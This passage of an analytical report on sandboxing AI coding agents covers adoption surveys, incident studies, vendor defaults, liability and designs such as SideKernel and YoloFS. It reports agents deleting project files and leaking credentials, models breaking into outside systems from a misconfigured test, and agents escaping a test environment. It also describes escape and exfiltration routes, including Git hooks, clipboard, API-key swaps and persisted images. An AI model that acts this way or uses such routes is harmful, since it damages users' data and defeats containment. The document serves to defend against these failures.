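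The largest dataset measures the permissions developers give their agents. UpGuard's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. By its count, one developer in five had let the agent take high-risk actions without human oversight. People who publish their personal settings may be less careful than most, and UpGuard sells security products.

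Permissions are a poor measure of isolation. Someone who allows everything inside a disposable virtual machine may be much safer than someone who approves each command on an ordinary laptop. Settings files can record whether Claude Code's own sandbox is on, so searching those files could produce a rough count of people who use it. The count would miss people who turn it on in the settings in their home folder or who use a container instead.

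Lack of skill doesn't look like a major obstacle for professionals. In a survey by Docker (2025), 92% of respondents in the IT industry used containers, compared with 30% in other industries. Docker has an interest in a high number, and packaging a finished product in a container is easier than working inside one all day. But most of the IT respondents already have the main tool they would need to sandbox an agent. In the same survey, 64% of developers did most of their work in an environment outside their own computer. An agent there can't read the keys and photographs on the developer's laptop, so some people may have part of the protection of a sandbox without having chosen one, and may answer "never" when asked how often they use one.

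### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied what happens when protection is missing or doesn't work. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from GitHub issues. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

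Eighty of the reports involved people who had let the agent act without asking. Forty-one involved a sandbox that didn't fit the work. Some of these sandboxes were too strict and blocked test suites, project builds or access to the graphics processor. Others were too loose, and the agent deleted project files it was allowed to change or leaked credentials the user had shared with the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues don't count the two groups separately, so it's unclear how many of the 41 reports involved sandboxes that were too strict.

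They do describe how users come to switch off a strict sandbox. When a command fails inside it, the harness offers to run the command again outside. The user accepts, and the command works. After this has happened several times, the user has good reason to blame the sandbox for the failures, and turns it off altogether. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Puts itself in more restrictive Sandbox mode*, a user described a similar case in which GitHub's command-line tool would work once and then fail until the user told the agent to turn off the sandbox.

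Offering to run a command outside the sandbox is still better than leaving the agent stuck, but people may remove a protection for one task and never restore it. One Cursor user in the study turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The reports also roughly indicate how much a sandbox could have prevented. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose scope was clear, 42% affected something outside the project: system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets in 13%. In the remaining 58%, the damage stayed inside the project folder, where most sandboxes let the agent write freely, so a backup would have been more useful. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% ended in some permanent loss.

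If every case had cost the same, a sandbox that perfectly protected everything outside the project would have prevented 42% of the harm in these reports, about half the 80% in the invented example. That is only $0.42 of harm per task, so even the convenient version, at $0.53, would have cost more than it saved. A stolen cloud key can cost far more than a ruined folder, so the share of the total loss prevented may be considerably higher. But the nine people who told Prasakis that a sandbox wasn't worth the effort may have been right about their own work, especially if it involved few secrets.

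None of this measures how often harm occurs. People post when an agent wipes their drive, but rarely when a sandbox stops a theft, which they may not even notice.

### What six vendors turned on

Zhong and colleagues also compared the sandboxes that six harnesses provide for shell commands.

| Harness | Sandbox for shell commands |
| :- | :- |
| Codex CLI | On, with an offer to rerun failed commands outside |
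| Cursor | On, with an offer to rerun failed commands outside |
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on |
| Gemini CLI | Off until the user turns it on |
| Copilot in VS Code | Off until the user turns it on |
| OpenCode | None |

Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, has changed the most since then. In May, GitHub (2026) announced that when a command needed the network, Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, would retry it with broader network access but keep the file protection. This removes less protection than running the command with no sandbox, though the broader access could make it easier to send stolen files out. In June, GitHub added local sandboxes for Copilot on macOS, Linux and Windows at no extra charge, limited at first to the shell commands that Copilot starts.

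A November release went further, applying the old idea that choosing a file gives permission to use it. According to Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reposts Microsoft's notes, a sandboxed Copilot session can read any file the user attaches, even from outside the project. The agent can't change the file, and its access ends with the session. Zed, which isn't in the table, also has its sandbox on by default.

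Some people can't use the sandbox that comes with their agent. Anthropic's built-in sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, so a Windows user has to install WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, or set up a container or virtual machine. In Prasakis's survey, 22 of the 68 agent users worked on Windows at least some of the time.

Of the 68 people in that survey, 26 used Codex and 13 used Cursor, which the table shows have their sandboxes on by default. Depending on how many used both, between 26 and 39 people had at least one such agent. That is at least as many as deliberately chose a sandbox, and none of them had to consider the question. But 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, whose sandbox users have to turn on themselves. Some of the seven who said they relied on their agent's built-in sandboxing may never have turned it on.

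### Sandboxes that are on in name only

People can also turn a sandbox on and then lose it without realizing. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent's own sandbox depends on operating system features that a container may not offer. If they are missing, the sandbox may fall back silently, so a careful user who puts the whole agent in a container could lose the inner sandbox without finding out. When Cursor launched its sandbox, some models didn't support it. For those models Cursor went back to a list of approved commands, so a user could lose the sandbox by switching models.

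Experts make this kind of mistake too. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The tests were supposed to be isolated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The people who ran these tests had certainly considered isolation and accepted the effort it took. An easier sandbox might have been harder to misconfigure, but they most needed a check that the tests were actually isolated.

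Checking that a sandbox works takes about a minute on a laptop. The user asks the agent to write a file outside the project and to open a website that isn't on the approved list, and both attempts should fail. Anthropic's guide to its sandbox includes a step for confirming that commands run inside the sandbox. Surveys don't measure how many users have run such a check, so any figure for sandbox use probably overstates how many are protected.

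### Developers, employers and vendors

When developers decide for themselves how much autonomy to give their agents, the choice depends more on the developer than on the kind of work. Wu and colleagues asked about 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security, and found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between the kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Most of the rest reflected how individual developers treated particular kinds of work, or was error. People seem to settle on a general level of trust and change it only a little for riskier work. If they treat isolation the same way, an attacker may be able to get company credentials from a careless developer even when a cautious colleague protects the same credentials.

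Employers can override these habits, and vendors gave them several new ways to do so in 2026. Anthropic lets a company enforce Claude Code's sandbox for every developer and prevent the program from starting if the sandbox can't run. In September, GitHub gave administrators control over Copilot's sandbox in the JetBrains code editors, including its access to files, the network and the Mac's password store. The editor locks the settings that administrators control. According to Releasebot's November notes, if a company requires the sandbox and an employee's machine can't run it, VS Code blocks the agent's terminal commands and tells the employee what is missing.

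An employer has more reason than an employee to insist on a sandbox. In the invented example from the start, the user left the sandbox off because half of its $1.60 benefit per task went to other people. An employer who bears both losses gets the whole benefit. If an administrator also handles the setup for hundreds of people, the cost per task falls from $1.23 to about $0.83, and the employer gains $0.77 per task. The employee still runs into a blocked task one time in 20 and gains nothing from the saving, so the employer has to prevent employees from turning the sandbox off, because telling them to use it isn't enough.

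Employers can change practice quickly through managed settings. Garner Health, a health company, used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, according to Anthropic. But that changed how agents' actions are reviewed, and no vendor in these sources reports how many companies require a sandbox. The new controls show that vendors expect demand from employers, which is weaker evidence of adoption than usage figures would be. Employers also can't reach everyone. Almost a third of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues answered as freelancers or independents, who have no administrator to set up their tools.

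The vendor's default matters most for people who have never changed a setting, because they get whatever the vendor chose. Anthropic used defaults to spread auto mode, but users still have to turn on Anthropic's sandbox.

Turning on a sandbox for everyone is riskier for a vendor than shipping auto mode. Auto mode removed prompts and let agents run for longer, so customers had an immediate reason to like it. A sandbox that is on for everyone will break somebody's build on the first day. The vendor then gets the complaint and may lose the customer, while the harm from a stolen key falls on the user and on strangers. OpenAI and Cursor turned their sandboxes on anyway, but offered to run failed commands outside them. That offer probably kept complaints down, but it is also how some users end up abandoning the sandbox.

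### Guidance and liability

Very little evidence shows whether outside pressure gets more people to sandbox their agents. Government advice may do little to change developers' behavior, because those surveyed by Wu and colleagues were already worried, and the more worried ones didn't use more safeguards. Advice might work better on the people who write company policy, because they can turn it into a locked setting, but it is unknown whether it has worked this way for agents.

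Liability could do more, because it would shift the loss to someone who could prevent it. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The case is less than three weeks old, too recent to have produced measurable changes.

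It also concerns a laboratory's own test, and a ruling against OpenAI would first affect how laboratories isolate their experiments. A developer who runs an agent unprotected on a laptop is in a different position, and so is a vendor that shipped its product with the sandbox off. To hold that vendor responsible, a victim would have to trace a stolen key to one agent session and show that the sandbox would have stopped the theft. It would be hard to prove that the sandbox would have helped if it lets programs read the whole disk and asks a tired user about each new domain.

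## What it costs in protection to make a sandbox convenient

A vendor can make a sandbox less annoying by engineering it better or by loosening it, and users can't easily tell which it did. In the adoption condition, better engineering lowers the cost of isolation without changing r, the share of harm that isolation prevents, while loosening the sandbox lowers both. In the invented example, a user without a sandbox lost an average of $1 per task, so each percentage point taken off r adds one cent to the average loss per task. A shortcut that saves ten cents of effort per task is therefore worthwhile if it lowers r by two points, but not if it lowers r by 20.

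Prasakis designed SideKernel, a Mac sandbox, around the complaints of sandbox users. One command typed in a project folder starts a new microVM with that folder attached and Claude Code already installed. SideKernel comes with a table of accepted risks, which makes it useful for studying these trade-offs. The table covers nine working features that address the three main barriers: sharing files, networking and rebuilding the environment. It lists a risk for only two of them, which looks like an undercount.

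### Sharing files

SideKernel automatically attaches the current folder and lets the agent read and write there. The accepted risk is that the agent may read, change or destroy anything in it. Claude Code has the same access when it runs directly on the Mac, so the risk shouldn't surprise anyone. A user who regularly pushes commits to a server can recover most of what an agent might ruin.

The table doesn't mention that a shared folder is also a way out of the virtual machine. Docker's sandboxes can attach a folder too, and Docker warns that some files in it run code on the host later. These include tasks that a code editor may run when the developer opens a project, and Git hooks, the automatic scripts that Cursor's sandbox protects. The developer probably wouldn't notice a hostile hook before it ran, because Git leaves hooks out when it lists changes.

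Docker offers a stricter arrangement called clone mode. The agent can read the repository but works on a private copy inside the virtual machine, and the developer fetches finished commits from there. Even an agent with full control of the machine can't alter the original repository. The developer has an extra step for every batch of work, and still has to read the changes before running them, as with a contribution from a stranger. The agent can also still read every file in the repository, including those Git ignores, such as `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords.

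Bringing a single file into the sandbox from elsewhere on the computer weakens protection much less. In SideKernel, the user drags the file into the Claude session and approves the transfer in a dialog outside the virtual machine. A hostile program gains access only to that file.

If a sandbox shares the host's clipboard, a hostile program could replace a command the user had just copied with a malicious one, which the user might then paste into a terminal on the host. SideKernel lets users copy text in both directions and paste screenshots into Claude, but the table lists no risk for this. Programs in Docker's sandboxes can write text to the host's clipboard but can't read the text already there, and Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before they paste.

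### Networking

SideKernel forwards ports automatically, so the developer can open a website running in the sandbox without extra steps. A small program in the microVM detects each newly opened port, and SideKernel makes it available on the Mac. The accepted risk is that a hostile agent can expose its own services, such as a fake login page at the address where the developer expects the test site.

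In Docker's sandboxes, the user can open each port with one command while the sandbox is running. In the three other sandboxes that Prasakis tested, the user has to list the ports before starting, often without knowing which ones the project needs. Having to name each port offers some protection against unexpected services, but having to restart the sandbox to open one adds none. A sandbox could instead prompt for the ports once per project and save the answer.

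SideKernel has a switch that blocks all outgoing traffic except to Claude's API. A developer who needs one package registry has to turn the switch off, which lets data go anywhere. This is much less safe than a list of approved domains, which Prasakis plans to add. Even with the switch on, data might leave through the API. An attacker got files out of Claude Cowork this way by supplying a different API key, so the exception is safe only if SideKernel refuses or replaces keys that aren't the user's.

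### Saving a machine that may be infected

SideKernel has a `save` command so that users don't have to set up their tools again. It stores installed packages and changed settings in a personal image, and later microVMs start from that image. The table lists no risk here either, but `save` can preserve whatever an attacker left behind, which would otherwise disappear when the disposable machine was deleted. If a user installed a package infected as litellm was and then ran `save`, every new machine would start with the malware in place, including machines for unrelated projects.

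The malware could perhaps run `save` itself instead of waiting for the user. Prasakis describes an approval on the host for bringing in outside files and for reopening the network, but none for saving.

According to Docker's *Architecture*, a Docker sandbox keeps its contents until the user removes it, and each sandbox has its own packages and settings. Malware in one sandbox would survive a restart, but it would not spread to the next project through a shared image. This is safer than SideKernel's approach but somewhat less convenient, because every new sandbox needs its own setup.

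The user should be able to keep most of the convenience without the risk by saving an image immediately after installing the tools, before the agent touches any project, and discarding all later changes. The image might still contain a malicious package if one of the tools was infected when installed, so someone would have to rebuild it from time to time, perhaps with a script that runs overnight.

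### Credentials that stay outside

Some conveniences make a sandbox safer as well as easier to use. Logging in to Claude again in every new virtual machine is tedious and leaves a credential where a malicious package can find it. SideKernel and Docker both keep the credential on the host and have a proxy add it to requests, much as Anthropic does with GitHub credentials in its cloud sessions. Docker gives the agent a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key after checking that the network policy allows the destination. If the user first logs in to Claude inside SideKernel, the key stays there only briefly before SideKernel moves it to the Mac's password store.

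As with the email assistant's password, a hostile program may still be able to use a credential that it can't steal. Docker's sandboxes, for example, give programs access by default to the host's SSH agent, a helper that holds private keys and uses them to authenticate logins. The keys never enter the virtual machine, but any program there could use the SSH agent to push code or log in to a server as the developer. Claude Code's cloud sessions are safer because the proxy also checks which branch a push goes to.

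Letting settings pass into a sandbox but not back out is another convenience that gives up little protection. SideKernel copies the user's Claude skills and plugins into each microVM before it starts, so Claude behaves as it does on the Mac. Docker's sandboxes share one store of skills but attach it read-only by default. If every sandbox could write to that store, a hostile program in one could leave instructions for the agents in all the others.

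### Nineteen out of 23

Prasakis also compared SideKernel with its rivals. Of 22 sandboxes, including SideKernel, six ran microVMs on a Mac and offered an interactive shell. One of the six wouldn't work for Prasakis, who put the other five through 23 tests based on the three barriers.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Environment (9) | Total (23) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
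| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

These scores count features and don't measure ease of use. A sandbox passes a test if it has a documented, built-in way to do the job, however awkward. Docker Sandboxes passed the test for bringing in an outside file, although the user has to open a second terminal, remember the sandbox's name and type the destination. SideKernel earned the same point for drag and drop. Prasakis chose this rule because SideKernel's developer was also the only tester and didn't want any score to depend on a personal opinion about effort. Notes on friction appear separately and don't affect the totals.

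The scoring still involved some judgement. The written definition of the outside-file test rules out commands typed on the host, yet Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM passed by using one. On a strict reading, each would lose a point, leaving SideKernel alone in first place. One point matters little here, but a comparison that depends on such judgements needs a tester who didn't build one of the products.

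The total is also a poor guide to security. It includes a point for opening a port on a running sandbox and a point for restricting traffic to approved domains, although only the restriction adds protection. None of the tests involved an attempt to break out of a sandbox, and SideKernel has had no formal security review.

In testing, none of the five sandboxes notified programs inside the virtual machine when a developer edited a file on the Mac. A test server that reloads after every edit would therefore probably keep showing the old page. The missing notifications inconvenience developers and add almost no protection.

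### Undoing changes instead of preventing them

Zhong and colleagues responded to their 290 reports of misused files by building YoloFS, which lets the agent work on the user's real system but makes its changes reversible. It is a filesystem for Linux that sits between the agent's commands and the actual files. Suppose an agent builds a project with a malicious dependency, whose build script tries to steal the SSH key and also damages files in the project:

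1. The agent runs the build without a permission prompt for the command.
2. The script tries to read the SSH key. By default, YoloFS asks before a program opens anything in the user's home directory outside the project, so it pauses the read and shows the user the path. The user refuses, and can tell YoloFS not to ask about that file again.
3. The script changes some project files. YoloFS puts the changed versions in a staging area, where the agent's commands see them, and leaves the originals alone.
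4. When the build ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed and which read the user refused.
5. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the snapshot taken before the build and tries a different dependency.
6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. The agent can't commit anything itself.

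Users can answer a permission prompt about a path more easily than one about a command. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, Codex turned a request to replace a word in a file into a small shell script with error handling. It then offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would have let it edit any file in place. An answer about a path covers only that file, or a whole folder if the user chooses one, whichever command is used.

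The researchers used 11 tasks to test whether agents notice hidden damage. In each task, an ordinary command did something destructive, such as a code checker deleting source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, the agent saw that a formatting tool had deleted two documents, went back to the earlier snapshot and only then read the script to find out why.

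In the other three tasks, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script had deleted the source folder, and Claude took this for normal behaviour. YoloFS still held the changes in staging, so a user could have rejected them. But a program simulated the user, so the test can't show whether a real person would have caught them.

Real reviews would also be harder. The test projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out. A separate speed test, based on work on the Linux kernel, ended with YoloFS committing more than 100,000 files. Nobody will read a list that long, and an attacker could disguise a change as part of the task. YoloFS would need to pick out the few changes worth a person's attention, such as new Git hooks and edits outside the project.

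The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation such as a copy or deletion. They compared YoloFS, running with Claude Code, against early-2026 versions of four ordinary agents.

| System | Tasks completed | User interactions per task | Interactions per task inside the project |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
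| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of times Claude Code needed the user. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where a sandbox can also let commands run without asking, and Codex needed its user just as rarely with its ordinary sandbox. So YoloFS interrupts the user about as often as a good sandbox does, and its advantages are better questions and the ability to undo changes. The test program approved every request, so the results don't show whether people would refuse harmful requests more often when they see a path.

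YoloFS can't take back a secret that a program has already read, so it asks for permission before some reads instead of relying on snapshots. By default, it doesn't ask about reads inside the project, so a password in a project's `.env` file is exposed. YoloFS also covers only files. If the agent sends an email, pays an invoice or deletes a record from a remote database, returning to a snapshot doesn't undo that, so YoloFS needs a network rule beside it. Because it shares the host's kernel, it also contains hostile code less securely than a virtual machine does.

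*Sandlock* can also hold back file changes until someone accepts them, and its developers suggest extending this to outgoing web requests, which the sandbox would hold until the user accepted the agent's work. This could work for an email or a public post, but not for a search or a package download, because the agent needs the result before it can continue.

### What still makes a virtual machine slow

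Starting a sandbox now causes little delay if it happens once per session. *Sandlock* lists start-up times of about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for a Firecracker microVM, 200 for gVisor and 300 for a Docker container run without administrator rights. Sandlock itself, which uses only features of the Linux kernel, added about five milliseconds on a Linux workstation.

Not every microVM starts as fast as Firecracker. Docker runs its microVMs on its own virtual machine software and says only that they are light enough to start "in seconds". On Macs, TechieTurtle42's *Comparing Apple's New Container Runtime to Docker Desktop* reports a start-up time of 0.92 seconds for Apple's tool, which gives each container its own virtual machine, and 0.21 seconds for Docker Desktop, whose containers share one. This is a single benchmark posted on a forum, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

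The difference becomes noticeable if every command gets a new machine. At 0.92 seconds per machine, 300 commands would add 4.6 minutes to a session. Running them all in one machine avoids the wait, but a malicious command can then interfere with later ones. Much of the delay can also come after the machine starts, while it loads libraries and data. *Readie* (2026) avoids this by starting from snapshots of memory with the libraries already loaded. It warns that faster methods that share live memory between requests can weaken the isolation between those requests.

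Virtual machines also tend to keep memory they no longer need. An agent uses much more memory when it runs a tool than when it waits for the model, but the host may not get that memory back afterwards. In *Tide*, Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) had the harness notify the host when a tool had finished and the agent was waiting. The microVMs then held 34% to 45% less memory on six tasks with three harnesses, and the harness ran 1% to 5% slower. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the same waste in production, where half of the microVMs last longer than 15.5 minutes and hold memory throughout.

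Both sets of measurements come from servers that run many agents at once. A laptop with one or two agents wastes less in total but also has less memory to spare. Docker says the virtual machine software in recent versions of Docker Desktop returns idle memory to the host, starts faster and reduces delays in file access. None of these improvements requires a weaker boundary. Few of the sandbox users in Prasakis's survey complained about speed.

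Graphics is a much harder problem. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* describes an experimental way to hand a whole graphics processor to a virtual machine. It works only on Linux computers with an x86 processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor that nothing else is using. That rules out Macs and any laptop whose only graphics processor also runs its screen. The user also has to build a bundle of drivers and rebuild it after upgrading Docker's sandboxes.

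On a Mac, ordinary Docker containers can't use Apple's graphics processor, and a macOS virtual machine gets only a virtual version of it. In *Metal Sandbox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed agents that could write programs for the real graphics processor and time them, so they ran the agents' commands directly on macOS instead of in a virtual machine. They used Apple's App Sandbox, which limits each agent to its own files and the system tools it needs. The agents get the full speed of the graphics processor, but their code runs on the host's kernel.

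In one session that Wang and colleagues measured, the graphics processor was busy for only 44 seconds out of nearly 32 minutes. An agent could perhaps do most of its work in a virtual machine and send only its graphics commands to a lighter sandbox on the host. This would protect the host during most of the session, but a hostile program would also try to send its commands to the lighter sandbox.

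### Which frictions protect something

A designer can decide whether a friction is worth keeping by asking what a hostile program inside the sandbox would gain from its removal. If the program would gain nothing, the friction is an engineering fault. The verdicts below are matters of judgement and assume that each friction is removed in the safest way available.

| Friction | What a hostile program would gain | Verdict |
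| :- | :- | :- |
| Slow start and wasted memory | Nothing | Engineering fault |
| Programs inside don't notice edits made on the host | Almost nothing | Engineering fault |
| Logging in to the agent again | Nothing, if a proxy holds the credential | Engineering fault |
| Reinstalling tools | Nothing, if the saved image predates any untrusted work | Engineering fault |
| Restarting the sandbox to open a port | Nothing | Engineering fault |
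| Naming each port | A way to put fake services on the laptop | Boundary, but a minor one |
| Choosing each outside file | Any file it can ask for | Boundary |
| Approving new domains | A route out for stolen data | Boundary |
| Reviewing changes before running them on the host | The developer's full rights | Boundary |
| No access to the graphics processor | Contact with large, complicated drivers | Some of each |

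The 33 current and former users named 45 difficulties from Prasakis's list. About two thirds concerned problems such as setup, crashes, speed and managing several sandboxes. Designers could mostly fix these without lowering r. The other third concerned files and ports, where something has to cross the sandbox boundary. Designers can make those crossings quicker, as SideKernel does with drag and drop, but the user still has to choose what crosses.
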